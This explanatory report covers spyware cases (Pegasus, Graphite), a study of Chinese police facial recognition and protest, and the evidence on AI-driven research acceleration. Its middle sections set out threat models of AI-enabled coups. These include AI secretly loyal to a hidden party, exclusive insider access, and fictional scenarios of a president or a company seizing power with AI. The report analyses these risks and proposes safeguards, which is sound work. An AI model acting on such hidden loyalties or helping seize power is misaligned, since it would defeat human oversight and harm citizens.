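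Each check had a weakness. NSO lost revenue whenever it turned a customer away. The ministry had to consider Israel's diplomatic interests as well as human rights, and the New York Times reported that Israeli officials encouraged NSO to keep working with Saudi Arabia after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. The contracts could be enforced only if somebody noticed a breach, and NSO said it could not see whom its customers were targeting. It could demand their records after a complaint, but people who didn't know that Pegasus was on their phone had no reason to complain.

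### What investigators found on the phones

Amnesty International and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, look for traces that Pegasus leaves on phones, such as the names of hidden processes and connections to web addresses already linked to NSO. These traces are good evidence that someone used Pegasus on a phone, but they usually don't identify the operator. Researchers infer who the operator was from who the victims were and what governments later admitted.

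| Country | Targets the researchers identified | The government's position |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Krzysztof Brejza, a senator hacked 33 times in 2019 while running the main opposition party's election campaign | The ruling party's leader admitted that Poland had Pegasus but denied using it against the opposition |
| Spain | At least 63 people connected with the Catalan independence movement | The intelligence chief reportedly said that judges had approved the surveillance of 18 |
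| Hungary | Investigative journalists, including Szabolcs Panyi | A ruling-party politician admitted that the interior ministry had bought Pegasus and said it had acted lawfully |
| El Salvador | 35 journalists and activists, 22 of them from the news site El Faro | It denied being a customer |

Poland, Spain and Hungary are members of the European Union, so a rule against selling to dictatorships would not have protected the people targeted there. Polish voters replaced their government in 2023, and the new justice minister said three agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some of those people may have been legitimate suspects. The minister disclosed this years after the election in which Brejza was a target.

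The best-known evidence is a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, which a group of news organisations working with Amnesty reported on in July 2021. They believed NSO's customers had selected the numbers. The reporters matched over 1,000 of them to their owners, including 189 journalists, 85 human rights activists and more than 600 politicians and officials. Being on the list did not prove that a phone had been hacked. Amnesty examined 67 of the phones and found that 23 had been infected and 14 showed signs of an attempt. Tests on the other 30 were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone.

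A number's presence on the list does not prove that anyone hacked the phone. The 37 positive results from 67 phones also cannot be extrapolated to the 50,000 numbers on the list, because the phones tested belonged to people whom reporters could reach and who agreed to a test. But the list was clearly connected to Pegasus in some way, because on several phones the first traces appeared very soon after the time listed beside the phone's number, in some cases within seconds.

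NSO replied that this was not a list of Pegasus targets and might have come from a service that checks whether a phone is connected to a network. It also called 50,000 far too high, saying its customers each targeted about 100 people a year on average. NSO and the reporters could both be partly right, because an agency might look up many numbers before deciding which phones to attack. The list would then show whom governments were interested in, and the forensic tests would show whom they attacked. Even on NSO's figures, dozens of customers would together have targeted several thousand people a year. Israel reportedly responded that November by cutting the number of countries that could buy its companies' hacking tools from 102 to 37.

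Pegasus has also helped catch dangerous people. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Mexican officials had used it to hunt the drug lord Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo. It also reported that European investigators had used Pegasus to stop terrorist plots and pursue a child abuse ring with suspects in more than 40 countries. Outsiders can't check how much Pegasus contributed, but the accounts are plausible, since criminals use encrypted phones too.

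Mexico is also where Citizen Lab found some of the earliest Pegasus attacks on journalists and lawyers. A vetting officer checking whether Mexico had a real problem with violent crime would have found that it did. NSO and the ministry vetted customers, but the same customer could use the spyware against both drug lords and reporters.

### WhatsApp's case against NSO

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 for using WhatsApp's servers to deliver Pegasus. The attacks had reached more than 1,400 people in 20 countries, according to the digital rights group Access Now. Few of those people could have brought such a case themselves, whereas WhatsApp had the servers' records and its parent company, now Meta, could pay lawyers for years.

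WhatsApp won, but the victory has so far cost NSO less than it first seemed. A jury awarded about $167 million in punitive damages in 2025. That October, Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled the award excessive and cut it to $4 million (Kovacs, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, 2025). The final judgment, including compensation, was $4,447,190 (Mealey's, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*, 2025).

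Hamilton also issued a permanent injunction forbidding NSO to target WhatsApp or its users. NSO appeared to fear this much more than the damages. It warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business," according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during NSO's appeal because the company had not made "a strong showing" that it would succeed, according to MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025).

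The appeal was still before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in May 2026. In Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), eleven civil society groups asked the judges to keep the injunction. One of the groups, the press freedom organization CPJ (2026), presented it as a way to protect journalists and human rights defenders from surveillance.

On 8 June, WhatsApp (2026) accused NSO of continuing to target its users and asked Hamilton to hold the company in contempt of court. Its evidence was a statement by one Meta security engineer, who had found 23 new accounts that resembled NSO's earlier test accounts. On 16 October, Hamilton ruled that this was not "clear and convincing evidence." *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) explains that WhatsApp had withheld details of how it found the accounts because spyware companies could use those details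 to avoid detection. Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason.

Access Now's lawyer Natalia Krapiva told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry." She overstates the effect of one ruling, since the injunction remains in force and WhatsApp could return with more evidence. Hamilton also had good reason for caution, because NSO could hardly defend itself against a detection method that nobody would describe. Still, the ruling makes the injunction hard to enforce, as WhatsApp can prove a violation only by disclosing the methods that help it find the next one.

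### Paragon and its democratic customers

Paragon, another Israeli spyware company, presented itself as a more responsible supplier. It said it sold its product, Graphite, to a select group of democracies and did not allow them to target journalists or activists. In January 2025, WhatsApp told roughly 90 people, including journalists and members of civil society groups, that they had been targeted with Paragon's spyware.

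Several of the people who received warnings were in Italy. A parliamentary committee confirmed in June that Italian intelligence agencies had used Graphite on two founders of a group that rescues migrants at sea, and concluded that the surveillance was lawful. It found no evidence that those agencies had targeted Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the news site Fanpage, who had also received a warning. The same month, Citizen Lab found traces of Graphite on the iPhones of two other journalists, including Cancellato's colleague Ciro Pellegrino.

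Paragon offered to help the Italian government find out whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato. Italy declined, and Paragon ended its contracts there. A supplier can therefore punish a customer it no longer trusts, as NSO also did. But Paragon could not force a government to reveal whom it had spied on, and Cancellato still did not know who had targeted him. Paragon could also still sell to other governments. In August 2025, the US immigration enforcement agency revived a $2 million contract with Paragon that the previous administration had paused.

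The Italian case also shows the limits of relying on a customer's legal system. Officials followed their own procedures when they spied on the two migrant rescuers, so a contract that banned only unlawful surveillance would have allowed the spying. Paragon's stricter promise about activists depended on the government agreeing with the company about who was an activist and who was a security risk.

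Better defensive AI could help people targeted with spyware. Apple and Google make the software on nearly all smartphones, and both joined Project Glasswing at its launch. When they fix a zero-day, Pegasus and Graphite can no longer use it, even if the customer is a government. But spyware companies can also use AI to search for flaws.

### Did protests lead Chinese police to buy facial recognition?

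The Pegasus record consists mostly of individual cases, which cannot show how much a surveillance tool changes politics overall. In *AI-tocracy*, the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this effect for facial recognition in China. They identified 7,837 Chinese companies that made the technology and searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from them. Police and other security bodies had signed 28,023 of the contracts with these companies. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

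The economists then collected 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. It counts protests, public demands and threats such as calls for a boycott. They compared the two sets of records across China's prefectures, which are large administrative areas usually centred on a city. Their first equation tests whether unrest in one quarter of the year leads to purchases in the next:

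$$AI_{i,t+1} = \beta\,\text{Unrest}_{it} + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \delta_t X_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

*AI* is the number of facial recognition contracts that security agencies in prefecture *i* sign in the following quarter. α and γ account for nationwide changes over time and lasting differences between prefectures. *X* covers local conditions such as income, population and government revenue, and ε is random variation. β is about 0.2 when unrest and contracts are both measured in *standard deviations*, a unit for how widely something varies. Based on the study's summary figures, about 18 extra episodes of unrest were followed by roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. Purchases peaked in the quarter after the unrest and rose only slightly before it.

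This timing suggests that police were reacting to protests, but something else could have caused both. A fast-growing city might have more disputes over land and more money for police technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to identify unrest that had arisen partly by chance. When people are protesting in many parts of China on the same day, a thunderstorm might hit one city but not its neighbour. The storm can change how many people turn out, but it has no obvious connection to the police budget.

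The economists took 18 weather measurements, such as rain, wind and visibility, and combined them with a record of whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. They then used a statistical method called LASSO to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. When they used only this predicted unrest, the estimated effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was only 0.24. Weather alone did not strongly predict unrest, so the result depends on combining weather with protests elsewhere. But weather alone did not predict police purchases either, which makes it less likely that storms affected budgets directly.

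### Did the technology reduce later unrest?

A simple comparison would be misleading here too, because police buy more facial recognition where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether the same protest-friendly weather produced less unrest in places that already had more of the technology:

$$\text{Unrest}_{it} = \beta_1 AI_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 W_{it} + \beta_3 (W_{it} \times AI_{i,t-1}) + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \delta_t X_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

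*AI* is all the AI that local security agencies had bought up to the previous quarter, and *W* is how favourable the weather was to unrest. β₂ is about 0.92 and β₃ about −0.23. A one-unit increase in *W* therefore raises unrest by 0.92 units in a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, but by only 0.69, about a quarter less, in one whose stock is one standard deviation larger. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, but cameras without the recognition software had no such effect.

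Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the security services made no clear difference to unrest. This suggests that richer or better-run local government was not the real cause, because those purchases should then have coincided with less unrest too. Prefectures with more past unrest did not respond differently to the weather either.

The result applies to surges in unrest, since in ordinary or unfavourable weather, prefectures with more police AI had about as much unrest as those with less. The main estimate is also fairly uncertain. In its simplest form it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it meets that threshold once the economists account for population.

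A year after buying the software, Chinese police departments were also hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. This suggests that the police were starting to need fewer people on the street, and so fewer who might refuse an order or talk to a reporter.

### What the suppliers gained

Beraja and colleagues next looked at companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture with above-average unrest. Over the following two years, each produced about ten more software products than would otherwise be expected, an increase of nearly half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers such as shops, and three or four were for governments. These companies had not been growing unusually fast before the contract.

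Data is the most likely reason. A company that analyses police video sees far more faces than it could photograph on its own, and it can use what it learns to improve a product for a retailer. Money and political connections could also explain the growth, so the economists compared police suppliers with companies whose first contract came from another public body in an equally restless place. The police suppliers still produced nearly ten more products. When the economists adjusted for company size and contract value, the difference fell to about four and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero, though it stayed significant in the version of the analysis based on weather. They consider this adjustment too strict, because a contract helps a company partly through the money it brings.

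The police suppliers also became three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, which the economists describe as a tripling. The numbers are small, since all 7,837 companies together made 176 export deals. The economists found no sign that companies without contracts suffered.

Together, these results describe a loop between the state and its suppliers. Unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition, which weakens later surges of protest. The contract gives the supplier money and data, and the supplier develops more software, some of which the police can buy next time. In CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China* (2022), a transcript of a think-tank event, Noam Yuchtman, one of the economists, adds that entrepreneurs under an autocrat usually have to fear that the state will seize their business. But a government that needs its AI companies has a reason to leave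 them alone, and the companies have a reason not to undermine a government whose data they need.

Democracies also support useful industries this way, and Beraja and colleagues mention the American military research that led to the internet. The political effect is different in China because citizens can't vote the government out. Protest is one of the few ways they can pressure officials, and the technology makes protests less likely when conditions favour them.

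### How far the findings reach

The study supports the individual links in the loop better than the loop as a whole. It does not test whether the suppliers' newer software was better at preventing protests than what the police already had. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI industry. They studied only facial recognition, so they could not tell whether its growth drew money and talent away from other fields.

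Censorship may have distorted the unrest data. If officials who bought more police AI also kept more protests out of the news, the technology would seem to work better than it did. The economists reply that Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest, and that they get similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. Their main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments. In Xinjiang, where surveillance is especially intense, these make up almost 40% of police AI contracts, so the study provides the least evidence about some of the most heavily surveilled people.

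The economists have published their data, but the paper is not in *Papers from the Institute for Replication Meta Database with reproducibility check data*, a list of studies that other researchers have taken up for checking. Separate research that counted cameras in street-view photographs found a similar pattern. Chinese cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, particularly where cameras were dense, while cameras alone made no reliable difference across a city. This correlation supports the original finding but does not confirm the estimates based on weather.

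The study also doesn't measure crime, so it can't show how much safer the cameras made anyone. They may well have helped, since research on American cities by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024) linked police use of facial recognition to lower homicide rates. A system that discourages a Chinese shopkeeper from joining a protest about unpaid wages could also make her safer from robbery.

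China's use of AI has also changed since the period these data cover. *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that found newer AI spreading through the party's "political control apparatus" between 2023 and 2025. Nobody has yet measured the effect of these newer systems on unrest as carefully as Beraja and colleagues did for facial recognition.

### When the customer uses the tool as intended

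Stricter vetting might have prevented some of the abuse of Pegasus. Israel could have refused more licences, and NSO could have demanded regular access to its customers' records. In China, vetting would probably have changed little. The police were the intended customers for facial recognition software and bought it through ordinary public contracts. Keeping order was their job, and a supplier's checks would have shown that they were following their instructions.

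Limits on the police could make a difference, but China's rules have mostly constrained others. In August 2023, the country's internet regulator proposed restrictions on facial recognition after court battles over private companies' use of it. The draft rules would be tighter for those companies than for the police. Laursen points out in *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* that security forces would not need permission to identify people.

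The technology has also spread to governments that could not have built it. David Yang, another of the economists, said at the CSIS event that China was the exporter in half of the world's facial recognition AI trade deals, and that its buyers were disproportionately autocracies and weak democracies. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises Stephen Kafeero's reporting from Uganda, where the government used Huawei's system against people involved in anti-government protests. Officials were also considering connecting the system to tax and immigration records. Many Ugandan organisations called for a ban, with little or no effect.

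## Could exclusive access to AI help a small group seize power?

Even with facial recognition, Chinese police needed officers, who could refuse an order. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that if a ruler could do without such people altogether, a very small group, or even one person, could take over a country, including an established democracy. Their argument concerns AI that outperforms top human experts at the skills most useful for taking power, such as hacking, weapons design, political strategy and persuasion. At the time, they thought AI was still far from that level.

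They name three risk factors. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only them. A developer could train AI that appears to serve its users but is secretly loyal to someone else. Or a few people could get exclusive access to capabilities that help with a coup. Either kind of loyal AI becomes dangerous mainly after governments and armies have handed important work to it. Exclusive access could be dangerous sooner, because the plotters only need to have the AI. Exclusive access is also the risk most similar to a standing defender advantage, since both involve keeping the best models from nearly everyone.

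### Why coups need other people

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups work without AI. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side without having to shoot each other. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won. They capture the radio station, announce that the generals support them, and rely on the lack of visible resistance to make the claim believable. A tenth of the army can succeed this way even if most soldiers prefer the old government, as long as those soldiers don't know how the others feel.

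An elected leader can also carry out an *executive coup* by removing the checks on his power one at a time. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades before it became authoritarian. This kind of coup is slower, and it requires judges, legislators and officials to go along with each step.

Either kind of attempt to seize power can fail if too few people cooperate. American soldiers strongly expect one another to obey the Constitution, so a general who announced a coup would probably find few followers. In Ghana, the leaders of one military coup eventually gave way to a more democratic government because many parts of society were unhappy with them.

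Sufficiently capable AI could remove this obstacle by doing the jobs of the people who refuse. A strike by tax officials would achieve little if software collected the taxes, and robot soldiers would follow orders to fire on civilians unless someone had designed them to refuse. Davidson thinks the plotters could succeed with control of only 10% of the robots if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

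Better AI could also help the plotters deal with the people who remain. Forethought describes plotters who hack into military communications to tell officers that the coup already has broad support. They might also find a flaw that many autonomous weapons share because one company's AI designed most of them. A group could use AI to engineer new weapons without employing anyone who might report the project. A head of state could use thousands of AI advisers to find legal loopholes, plan alliances and write a different message for every group of voters.

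### How access could narrow

By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink further because training costs are rising quickly and a government might merge the companies into one national project. The top developer could then extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its rivals or sabotaging them. It can also deny rivals access to its model, as Anthropic does in a limited way with a filter meant to stop Fable 5 from helping to build frontier models.

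Access could also narrow inside a company. Security rules might bar most employees from using a dangerous model, while the chief executive demands unmonitored use of it in the name of productivity. A head of state could make the same demand in the name of national security. Many researchers now need the best models to do their jobs. If AI took over that research, the company could dismiss them, leaving few people who knew what the newest model could do.

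AI-assisted research could turn a small early lead into a larger one. Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and both improve at the same pace until their models can do much of the research, at which point each company's pace doubles. In the three months before B reaches that point, A makes six months' worth of progress at the old pace, so its lead in capability doubles. If the pace became ten times faster instead, A's lead would be two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

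In both cases, though, B is still only three months behind. For that delay to grow, A has to do something B can't copy, such as spending its early profits on chips that B can't get. If the delay stays at three months, opponents of a coup will soon have the same tools as the plotters, however impressive those tools are. The plotters would have to finish, or at least become very hard to remove, before then.

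In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year worldwide. Total research effort should therefore start to grow much faster once AI does about as much research as people do. They count a takeover by whoever controls such AI among the main dangers. But they expect less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. This would probably include many kinds of weapons, since a secret group that could write software quickly would still have to build and test its drones.

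### A president's route and a company's route

In one of Forethought's short fictional scenarios, a head of state moves all frontier AI development into a new government agency, citing national security, and gets exclusive personal use of its best models. The leader uses them to plan campaigns that give the ruling party landslide victories, to watch the public, and to take selected opponents to court. The leader then uses them to carry out a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power, claims emergency powers, and eventually dissolves the legislature.

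In another, a company automates its research, replaces its employees and produces years' worth of new technology in months. It raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones, which attack key military and government officials. Thousands more drones patrol the capital while the chief executive announces a new government.

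Both stories depend on the same four assumptions, but in different ways.

| Assumption | Head of state | Company |
|---|---|---|
| AI is better than top human experts | At political strategy, persuasion, law and hacking | At research, manufacturing and weapons design as well, with robots that can replace workers |
| The gap is large enough | Opposition parties, courts and journalists have nothing comparable | The armed forces and rival companies have nothing comparable |
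| The plotters can keep a secret | Nobody can prove who carried out the cyberattack | Nobody realises in time that the factories are making weapons |
| Resistance is weak | Legislators and judges accept the new agency, and officials obey or lose their jobs to AI | The government does not act until the company is too strong to stop |

A head of state would need much less capable AI to seize power. A president already commands the police and the army, can lawfully keep many things secret, and can pause for a year if the public objects. Even AI that fell short of top experts could help with surveillance and selective prosecution, because reading everybody's file is becoming less expensive.

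A company would start in a much weaker position. It has no army, and its data centres are large and need enormous amounts of electricity. In June 2026, a single letter from the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off two models for every customer. A company could plausibly seize power only if officials failed to act until robots had made it independent of its suppliers, staff and the power grid. An executive might have a better chance by building secret loyalty into AI that the army then buys, but the military would have to automate itself first.

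### How far ahead are the people inside?

The public had little evidence about these internal leads until November 2026, when METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reported on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

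The main public measurement uses AECI, an index that combines Anthropic's results on many tests into one score. METR estimated that the score had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is hard to see in the public models alone. The unreleased models make it much harder to defend the view that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change of pace, though that would be a reasonable conclusion from the public models.

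新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists scores from METR's appendix. Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in September or October and had not released, scored 178.6. The public model Claude Opus 5.5 scored 174.5, and the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 172.5. By this measure, people inside Anthropic had a more generally capable model than the public had, but vetted users of Mythos 5.1 did not.

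Anthropic earlier put the long-run trend at about 13.6 points a year. If the scale has stayed the same, the 4.1-point difference between Model 4 and Opus 5.5 would represent more than three and a half months of progress at that pace. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast, Model 4 was roughly two months ahead. Anthropic released its 5.2 models later in November, so the public may already have made up part of that lead.

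Two months is a small lead for anyone planning a coup, but insiders may also have far more computing power. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, informally guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. If he is even roughly right, the number of copies insiders can run may matter more than how good each copy is.

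METR's estimate also implies that AI is helping Anthropic's researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If *c* and *a* are their contributions to the yearly growth rate, and total growth doubles while *c* stays the same, the contribution of algorithms has to rise by a factor of

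$$\frac{2(c+a)-c}{a} = 2 + \frac{c}{a}$$

Cotra puts this factor at roughly 2.5 to 3, which is what the formula gives if compute contributes 50% to 100% as much as algorithms. She widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this to about 10 because the easiest ideas run out sooner when progress is fast.

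Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times. Neither figure is reliable enough to settle the matter. People often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and Cotra's answer would be smaller if labour mattered more than experiments. Cotra works for METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

### What the estimate says about secrecy and rivals

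In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

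An outsider in August would therefore have known that progress was speeding up, but would have been a little too confident that its pace had not yet doubled. This is much less serious than hiding a weapons programme. But outsiders learned more only because Anthropic gave METR access, and the company still controlled what they could read. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers move faster, is sensible, but a company with worse intentions could give the same reason.

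The estimate does not show that Anthropic is pulling ahead of its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress across the field on three of four measures, apparently because of models that reason before they answer. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from shortly before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.6 times for both OpenAI and Anthropic. If all companies are accelerating at a similar rate, a three-month lag will represent more progress than it used to, but the lag will not necessarily get longer.

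In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and that much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Seizing power would involve tasks without clear answers, such as planning a campaign or winning over a general. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very important work to the central parts of model training without human help. Anthropic therefore still needs many researchers who know what its best models can do, and any of them could object to how the company uses those models.

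### Wide access has its own coup risk

Giving everybody the best models would prevent a few people from monopolising them, but it would also help small groups that want to cause chaos. Suppose twenty people want to disrupt a disputed election. Today they might need a large team of skilled hackers to shut down, on the same night, the phone network and the systems that report results. With an open-weight model as good as Mythos and no company monitoring how they use it, they might manage it themselves. A group that can keep others from responding in time may not need many soldiers to seize power.

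A head start for defenders could make such an attack fail if phone companies, election offices and the army fixed their security flaws first. Forethought also wants governments and AI developers to use advanced hacking abilities to secure critical systems, with several people monitoring how they do so. The NSA may have done useful preparation of this kind when it used Mythos to test American classified networks.

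Project Glasswing therefore both reduces and increases the risk. It helps important organisations repair their systems, and the people who run those systems get to know the AI developers before an emergency. But one company decides whose systems are important enough to protect, without rules that the public has agreed to. People planning a coup would also have good reason to bribe, threaten or infiltrate whoever controls the access list, or to use the government's power over the company to get onto it.

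Exclusive access to AI mostly helps insiders such as presidents, generals and executives, who already have some authority and could govern after a successful coup. Wide access mostly helps outsiders, who might shut down a capital city for a day but, according to Singh, would still have to persuade the army that they were in charge. Wide access therefore seems more likely to cause disruption than a change of ruler, unless the outsiders are working with someone who has troops. Repairing shared software helps against both groups. Keeping the best model from the public for years helps mainly against outsiders, and it gives insiders a larger advantage.

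### Rivals, leaks and short delays

One objection to the coup scenario is that several companies have nearly equal models, so if one chief executive tried to seize power, the government could turn to the other companies for help. Forethought accepts that the risk is much higher with a single leading project, but thinks it would remain serious with several. Competition protects a government quite well against a company, but it does less to protect citizens against their government, which can buy from every company, pressure them all at once, or merge them. In this way, a president could gain exclusive access within months, even if the industry had been competitive.

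People also leak secrets. Anthropic could not keep Mythos secret until its announcement, and leaks alone would probably defeat a plot that involved hundreds of employees. But this protection weakens as AI replaces the employees. Leaks are also most useful when someone can act on them. If a newspaper reports that the president has a private AI system for choosing which opponents to prosecute, the courts and the legislature still have to be strong enough to stop it.

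A third reason for doubt is that leads in AI are short. Open-weight models trail the best ones by about half a year at hacking, and Anthropic's public models were about two months behind its internal ones. An executive coup like Venezuela's takes years, so the opposition would have a model as good as the president's original one long before the president finished removing judges. By then, though, the president would have a newer model and probably far more computing power to run it.

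A short lead in AI would be most dangerous if the plotters could seize power in days, for example by hacking an automated army. Few countries have automated enough of their fighting for that to work today. The danger of a lead of a few months therefore depends heavily on how quickly armies replace soldiers with robots and how many people must approve orders to them.

### How experts rate the concentration of power

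Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks over a five-year horizon. They used the *Delphi method*, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

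Power centralisation had the fourth-highest average severity, at 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it all scored 3.49, so the order of the top four means very little. On average, the experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures, and an 11% chance if they took practical, affordable ones. When participants chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, 23.5% included it. Only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often, at 26.8%.

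Saeri and colleagues defined the risk behind the 18% figure as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, especially those with powerful AI, and so increasing inequality. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. The 18% is not an estimate of the chance of a coup, since an expert who expected a few companies to dominate the economy could give a high number without expecting anyone to attempt one.

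The numbers may be too high. Some participants nominated themselves, and people who study a danger tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. The 95% confidence interval, from 12.1% to 24.8%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average and does not correct for a bias that its members share. The experts also disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was, and they disagreed more about risks such as power centralisation because these have no historical record.

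The ratings are better evidence about priorities. Specialists in many areas of AI risk think the concentration of power deserves attention alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and they doubt modest measures would be enough. One participant called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it. The study did not cover which measures would work. It also ended before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, so the experts were not judging Glasswing or the government's interventions in 2026.

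## Proposals for protecting society without entrenching power

Most plans for AI security focus on who must not have the strongest models. Researchers who study AI-enabled coups add a second problem, that the people who have these models might use them against everyone else. A plan that addresses both problems has to specify who chooses the defenders, by what criteria and for how long. It also has to specify who hears appeals, who oversees the arrangement, and whether courts, legislatures, opposition groups and the press get access.

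### Keeping dangerous capabilities scarce

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to treat the most dangerous AI as they treat enriched uranium. They would let a technology spread freely if it helps defence more than attack. If it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe, they would keep it from terrorists and small hostile states. They put AI that can engineer viruses or attack power grids in this second group.

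Hendrycks and colleagues propose three barriers. The first is a licence for selling advanced AI chips. It would record who receives each chip, and inspectors would check that the chip stays with that recipient. Chips could also determine which country they are in by timing signals from known landmarks, and shut down if nobody renews their authorisation. The second barrier is protecting models' parameters from theft, and an international agreement not to publish models that match expert virologists. The third is at the point of use. Companies would verify customers before relaxing safeguards, governments would test the safeguards, and developers would share legal responsibility for catastrophic misuse. Here Hendrycks and colleagues prefer liability to licensing because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

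The plan limits governments in one respect, by opposing any attempt by a single state to monopolise advanced AI. It assumes that rivals would sabotage a state that tried. But a rival has little reason to sabotage AI that a government uses only against its domestic opposition. The customer checks also favour established organisations, since companies could keep safeguards on for new anonymous accounts and remove them for business customers.

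### A capability that gets cheaper every year

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such restrictions have to become more intrusive over time. Suppose it takes 10,000 advanced chips to train a model that can design a dangerous virus. If algorithms keep getting about six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a year later the same training would take about 1,700.

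| Time | Chips needed | Whom inspectors have to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10,000 | A few companies with very large data centres |
| After 2 years | about 280 | Start-ups and university departments |
| After 4 years | about 8 | Anyone with one well-equipped server |

Tracking chips would probably fail before the last row of the table, so a government determined to keep the capability scarce would have to control knowledge as well. Kapoor and Narayanan think it would need to restrict open-weight models, limit online access to capable ones and license releases. They ask supporters of these controls whether they would also restrict researchers' movement between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan expect demands for more government power to keep growing unless supporters say where they would stop. They add that governments built the nuclear regime once, but AI will not be the last digital technology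 that helps both attackers and defenders.

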